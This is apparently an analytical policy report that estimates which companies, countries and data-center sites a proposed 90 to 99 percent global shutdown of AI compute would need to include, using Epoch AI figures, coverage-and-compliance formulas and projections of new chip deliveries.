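One estimate is that US jurisdiction reaches up to 80 percent of AI data centers. But its 54 percent figure for the share located in the US covers large data centers of all kinds, and it assumes US companies have the same share in China as in other foreign countries, although its dataset has large gaps there. By Epoch AI's figures, 72 percent of AI compute is in the US and 18 percent is outside both the US and China. If US companies operate 48 percent of that 18 percent, US jurisdiction reaches about 81 percent of the total. Using the 56 percent figure for AI projects instead gives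 82 percent. If US companies also operate three quarters of the projects with no known operator, as they do of the rest by value, the result is between 85 and 86 percent.

An estimate of 80 to 85 percent is therefore reasonable. About 72 points of that are on US territory, where the US government can send police. The other 8 to 13 points depend on companies obeying and host countries allowing it. The US could cut the world's compute by a factor of 3.6 if every host country refused, or by a factor of 5 to 7 if they all agreed. Buterin's figure of 90 percent implies a factor of 10.

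## Who a 90 percent cut would have to include

The US could reach at most 80 to 85 percent of the world's AI compute, so a 90 percent cut would need other participants. That could mean one more government or several hundred companies, depending on whether one counts countries, companies or sites.

### The coverage and compliance formula

Let $s_i$ be holder $i$'s share of the world's compute and $f_i$ the fraction of its own compute that it switches off. The cut is then

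$$\text{cut} = \sum_i s_i f_i$$

The holders can be companies, countries or sites, as long as each chip is counted only once. A 90 percent cut leaves at most 10 percent of the world's compute running. If Google, which has 25 percent of that compute, switched off nine tenths of its chips, its remaining chips would account for 2.5 percentage points of the 10 percent.

The next table shows what fraction of the covered compute has to stop, on average, for a given coverage.

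| Coverage | Compliance needed for a 90% cut | Compliance needed for a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | Impossible |
| 95% | 94.7% | Impossible |
| 99% | 90.9% | 100% |
| 100% | 90% | 99% |

Under Buterin's hardware lock, holders could not choose their own $f_i$, because the weekly signatures work for every device or none. Every locked chip would have the same $f$, and the cut would equal the locked share minus any chips whose owners had defeated the lock.

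The formula measures capacity and ignores how heavily the chips are used. In estimating China's demand for compute, ChinaTalk assumes that chips serving finished models are busy 55 percent of the time and training clusters 80 percent. If holders outside the cut raised their use from 55 to 80 percent, they would get 45 percent more work out of the same chips. Cutting capacity to a tenth would then leave 14 to 15 percent of the previous work, which is a reason to aim for a cut somewhat above 90 percent.

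### Holders that can defeat the cut alone

A 90 percent cut must include every holder with more than a tenth of the world's compute, because if one of them refuses, the cut fails even if everyone else switches off every chip. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the four largest owners each held more than a tenth at the end of 2025. The last column assumes that everyone else complies fully.

| Company | Share, end of 2025 | Rough range | Least it must switch off |
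|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 21–29% | 60% of its compute |
| Microsoft | 17% | 14–21% | 41% |
| Amazon | 12% | – | 17% |
| Meta | 12% | 9–14% | 17% |

Each company's range comes from dividing the ends of its interval by the central estimate of the world total, 20 million H100e. The ranges are probably too wide, because part of each interval reflects uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales.

A year of purchases could change whether a 90 percent cut has to include Amazon and Meta. Epoch AI's downward-adjusted estimates for the quarter ending in January 2026 put Meta at between 11 and 12 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue and Amazon at about 8 percent. Counting Meta's AMD chips and Amazon's Trainiums as well, each company got roughly 10 percent of the new compute. If each kept getting that share while the world's stock of compute grew 2.6-fold, both would end 2026 with just under 11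 percent of the total.

In practice, a holder with less than a tenth of the compute could defeat the cut, because other holders will leave some of theirs running. If exemptions and evasion already leave 5 percent of the total running, the cut has to include every holder with more than 5 percent. Smaller holders could also defeat the cut by refusing together. Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX could have done so with their combined share of about 12 percent at the end of 2025, though none of them could have alone.

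By any estimate, a 90 percent cut would have to include the US. China has about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, almost exactly the share that could keep running. If it refused to take part, the rest of the world would have to switch off practically everything.

### The count by company

The table adds the holders one by one, using their shares at the end of 2025. The last column gives the factor by which the world's compute would fall if every holder up to that row switched off all their chips.

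| Holder added | Share | Running total | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 25% | 1.3 |
| Microsoft | 17% | 42% | 1.7 |
| Amazon | 12% | 54% | 2.2 |
| Meta | 12% | 66% | 2.9 |
| Oracle | 5% | 71% | 3.4 |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 75% | 4.0 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 3% | 78% | 4.5 |
| Chinese owners, legal chips only | 5% | 83% | 5.9 |

The last row groups together an unknown number of companies. An order from Beijing would presumably cover them all, so they count as one signatory, but each company's compliance would still have to be checked.

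The remaining 7 percentage points came to about 1.4 million H100e at the end of 2025. One way to cover them is to add the chips smuggled into China, about 0.66 million H100e, and the next 15 neoclouds after CoreWeave, which together had at most 0.85 million. That would bring coverage to just under 91 percent, so a 90 percent cut would require everyone on the list to switch off 99 percent of their compute. The Chinese authorities would also have to find chips whose owners have reasons to hide them.

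Without the smuggled chips, the list gets much longer. Including the 15 neoclouds would still leave a gap of 550,000 H100e. Adding Tesla's 120,000 would reduce the gap to 430,000, and closing it would take another 430 companies with 1,000 H100e each.

The ranking of the holders has changed little since then. The seven American companies probably still had about 78 percent in November 2026. Anthropic may need to be added as an eighth by the end of the year. Epoch AI expects it to own 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026 if its orders and analysts' forecasts hold.

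### The count by country

The US has 72 percent of the world's AI compute on its territory, and China has about 10 percent. Together they could cut the world's compute by about 82 percent, or a factor of 5.6, if they eliminated everything on their territory. A 90 percent cut would require another 8 percentage points from the countries that share the remaining 18 percent.

The number of countries needed depends on how evenly those 18 points are spread. Apart from the US and China, 31 countries have public cloud regions with AI chips. If they all had equal shares, 14 of them would have to join. If the second-largest had half as much as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on, the top three would be just enough. Including the US and China, the full list would then have between 5 and 16 countries.

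A list with names on it is more speculative. Malaysia comes first, with at least 1.8 percent of the world's compute. Nvidia's sovereign AI customers, mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK, bought chips equal to 6 to 7 percent of the world total in 2025. If these chips are all in the five countries and their share has held up, the sum is

$$72 + 10 + 1.8 + 6.5 \approx 90\%.$$

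That makes eight countries, and exempting even one site would leave the cut short of 90 percent. American cloud regions in the same countries would add some margin. But Pilz and colleagues found in early 2025 that the UK, Germany and Japan played only minor roles in large AI systems, so the UK may contribute less than its place on Nvidia's list suggests.

The shortest list has only two countries, the US and China, but it depends on the consent of others. US companies own perhaps 8 to 13 percent of the world's compute in other countries. If the US government ordered those companies to stop everywhere and the host governments allowed it, the US and China together would cover 90 to 95 percent of the world's compute. A 90 percent cut would then require 95 to 100 percent compliance. The host governments would only have to let the local subsidiaries comply.

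### The count by site

Shutting down the 99 located sites would stop about 45 percent of the world's AI compute, reducing the total by a factor of 1.8. Even if their share were 78 percent, the top of Epoch AI's interval, shutting them all down would not achieve a 90 percent cut.

This share moves much faster than the other two. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, gave it as roughly 27 percent for July, when the database had more than 60 sites. Four months later, after many additions to the list, it was 18 points higher. (Liang also gives the sites a combined 12 million H100e, which would have been well over a third of the world total at the time, but that number includes sites still under construction.)

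Based on the earlier low and high estimates for small sites, a 90 percent cut would have to include about 200 sites in the low case and 600 in the high case. In the low case, the missing compute includes 45 large sites and many chips still in boxes. Inspectors would have to visit those 45, about 60 small sites and the 99 known ones, and somebody would have to make sure the boxes stayed closed. In the high case, the missing compute includes only nine large sites, but inspectors would also have to visit almost 500 small ones, along with the 99 known sites. A government that had the addresses could manage either number, but nobody outside the companies has them.

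### Which uncertainty matters most

The next table repeats the counts with less and more favourable inputs.

| Group that switches off everything | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven US companies and legal Chinese owners | 69% | 83% | 85% |
| The same, plus holders of smuggled chips in China | 70% | 87% | 92% |
| US and China, by location | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| The same, plus US companies' chips in third countries | 89% | 92% | 96% |
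| The 99 located sites | 30% | 45% | 78% |

In the pessimistic company counts, the hyperscalers are assumed to own 50 percent of Nvidia's compute instead of 60, and untracked chips are assumed to make up a tenth of the world total and belong to nobody on the list. In the optimistic counts, the untracked chips all belong to the hyperscalers. In the second row, the number of smuggled chips also varies from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, the ends of the interval in Epoch AI's estimate. In the country counts, the US share stays at 72 percent and China's varies from 7 to 15 percent, to reflect the uncertainty about its total stock.

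Smuggled chips are part of what Nvidia sold, so if more were smuggled to China, fewer are with small owners elsewhere. Heavy smuggling therefore makes a cut easier if Beijing takes part and can find the chips, and harder if it doesn't.

The located share is by far the least certain, with 48 points between the two ends of its range, compared with 7 or 8 for the country counts. It matters more than anything else for a plan that relies on public lists of sites, but a government that can demand records from owners has less reason to worry about it.

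For such a government, consent and compliance matter more than better chip statistics. Host countries' consent adds about 10 percentage points, which determines whether the US and China can reach 90 percent by themselves. Compliance has about as large an effect. If the holders in the fourth row switched off an average of 90 percent of their compute instead of all of it, the central estimate would fall from 92 to 83 percent.

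### Whether a handful of firms is enough

There is a strong case that a short list of companies would be enough for a cut of up to about 80 percent. Seven companies, all American, can cut the world's AI compute by a factor of 4.5, or about 78 percent. Each knows where its chips are and can switch them off without waiting for an inspector.

Beyond that, each additional percentage point takes many more orders. One percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 was 200,000 H100e, and Google had 25 times that much. Getting one percent from smaller holders would take three or four of the neoclouds that rank below CoreWeave, 200 companies with 1,000 H100e each, or 2,000 university clusters with 100 each. No plausible correction to the ownership figures would bring seven firms to 90 percent, so "a handful of firms" is wrong as a claim about Buterin's number.

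The long tail is less of an obstacle than the number of owners suggests, however, because a government can issue one rule that applies to all 430 companies instead of negotiating with each. Many owners would obey a clear legal duty with penalties attached. Perhaps two to sixteen governments would have to agree to the cut, and hundreds or thousands of owners would then have to comply. With so many owners, compliance would be slow and incomplete, but no single owner could block the cut.

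Who keeps the last 10 percent also matters. Suppose Google switched off 60 percent of its chips and everyone else switched off all of theirs. The remaining tenth of the world's compute would belong to one company with the staff and networks to train a very large model. If thousands of small owners held that tenth instead, most of them couldn't combine their chips for one job, although an AI developer could try to rent from many of them at once. For slowing the largest models, full compliance by the big owners therefore matters more than shutting down the last few percent of compute in server rooms.

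Going from an 83 percent cut to a 90 percent cut would set the world's AI hardware back by about another five months. In November 2026, with a world total of about 37 million H100e, an 83 percent cut would leave 6.3 million, roughly what the world had in late 2024. A 90 percent cut would leave 3.7 million, about the level of mid-2024. The larger cut would not undo the improvements in algorithms since then.

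### Why 99 percent is a different task

Buterin's range of 90 to 99 percent means cutting AI compute by a factor of 10 to 100. In November 2026, a 99 percent cut would leave 370,000 H100e worldwide, as much as Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta alone had in October 2025.

A 99 percent cut would have to include every holder of more than 1 percent of the world's AI compute, whereas the threshold for a 90 percent cut is 10 percent. All seven US companies and Malaysia are above the 1 percent threshold. The five largest sites each have more than 2 percent of the world's compute, so any one of them could defeat a 99 percent cut by staying on. No single site could defeat a 90 percent cut, since the largest has only about 4 percent.

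A 99 percent cut would have to include groups that a 90 percent cut could partly ignore. Companies with their own chips hold about 4 percent of the world's AI compute, so at least three quarters of their compute would have to stop even if every other chip in the world were off. Universities and public laboratories hold about 1 percent, which is as much as could keep running worldwide. If 5 percent of the world's compute sits in 10,000 server rooms with 200 H100e each, owners would have to shut down more than 8,000 of them.

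Errors that hardly affect the 90 percent count would also decide whether a 99 percent cut is possible. The gap that Juniewicz found between Malaysian and Chinese trade records may represent 0.9 percent of the world's compute, and a 99 percent cut would leave only 1 percent running. Epoch AI doesn't track some makers' chips at all, and if those chips were 3 percent of the total and nobody ordered them shut down, 99 percent would be out of reach. Some of the smallest holders are individuals. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a merchant in Shenzhen with 60 Nvidia A100s, equal to 19 H100e, and a college student with six.

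A 90 percent cut would mostly require agreements between governments and orders to big companies. A 99 percent cut would require a nearly complete register of AI chips and very few exemptions. Hardware locks might achieve a 99 percent cut once nearly all chips in use had them, but orders to owners of existing chips probably wouldn't.

### New chips outside the cut

All these counts are for the first day of the cut. Buterin wants it to last one to two years, and chipmakers could keep supplying the holders who aren't part of it during that time.

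Let $u$ be the share of the original stock that keeps running, $m$ the share of new chips that goes to holders outside the cut, and $g$ the factor by which the world's stock grows in a year. After $t$ years, the running compute, as a fraction of the level before the cut, is

$$u + m\,(g^t - 1).$$

The formula assumes that the covered holders leave their new chips off as well. With $u = 10$ percent and the current growth factor of 2.6, it gives the following results.

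| Share of new chips going outside the cut | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 16% | 26% | 68% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 154% |
| All | 71% | 170% | 586% |

Even if the outside holders kept receiving only their usual tenth of deliveries, their compute would double about every nine months. Two years after a 90 percent cut, total compute would be only 32 percent below its original level. With these deliveries continuing, keeping compute at or below a tenth of the original level would require an initial cut of 96 percent for one year, or between 98 and 99 percent for two.

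The two-year result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3-fold a year would bring the outside holders to 33 percent after one year and 109 percent after two. If sales stayed flat at around 9 million H100e a quarter, those holders would reach only 19 percent after one year and 28 percent after two.

Capacity for running finished models would come back faster. If the tenth left outside the cut grew 4.6-fold a year, the rate of Epoch AI's inference index (90 percent interval 4.2 to 5.1), it would reach 46 percent of the original capacity within a year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Epoch AI expects this growth to slow, because the jump from Nvidia's Hopper chips to Blackwell was unusually large.

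Production would probably fall if the largest customers stopped using their chips. But CNAS (2026), a US think tank on security policy, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the AI buildout, with demand growing faster than manufacturers can add capacity. Buyers who had been waiting would take some of the chips that Google or Microsoft no longer wanted, though they couldn't power all of them. A quarter's output of 9 million H100e needs around 8 gigawatts of IT power, while the tenth of the world's stock outside the cut runs on roughly 3.5. So the bottom row of the table is unrealistic beyond the first few months, and even the 25 percent row would require a lot of quick construction.

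If only the US and China took part, the cut would start below 90 percent and shrink as other countries added compute. Those countries would start with 18 percent of the world's original total. If 78 percent of new compute kept going to the US and about 10 percent to China, the other countries would get about 12 percent. If production also stayed on trend, they would have 38 percent of the original total after a year.

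Stopping deliveries takes far fewer participants than stopping installed chips. By Voronoi's figures, Nvidia, Google and either AMD or Amazon accounted for 92 percent of the compute that the five largest designers sold in the fourth quarter of 2025. All four companies are American, so a single government could stop most deliveries, though none could stop 90 percent of installed chips alone. If China did not take part, Huawei's expected output for 2026 would add about 2.4 percentage points a year, enough to reduce a 90 percent cut to just under 88 percent.

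A stop on deliveries would also have to cover chips that nobody has bought yet. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30 percent of a quarter's sales. If that inventory were all finished AI chips valued at their selling price, it would equal about 0.9 million H100e, or more than 4 percent of the world's stock. The real figure could be quite different, because inventory includes parts and companies normally value it at cost. But even half of the 0.9 million H100e, sold to holders outside the cut, would use up more than 2 of the 10 percentage points that a 90 percent cut would leave.
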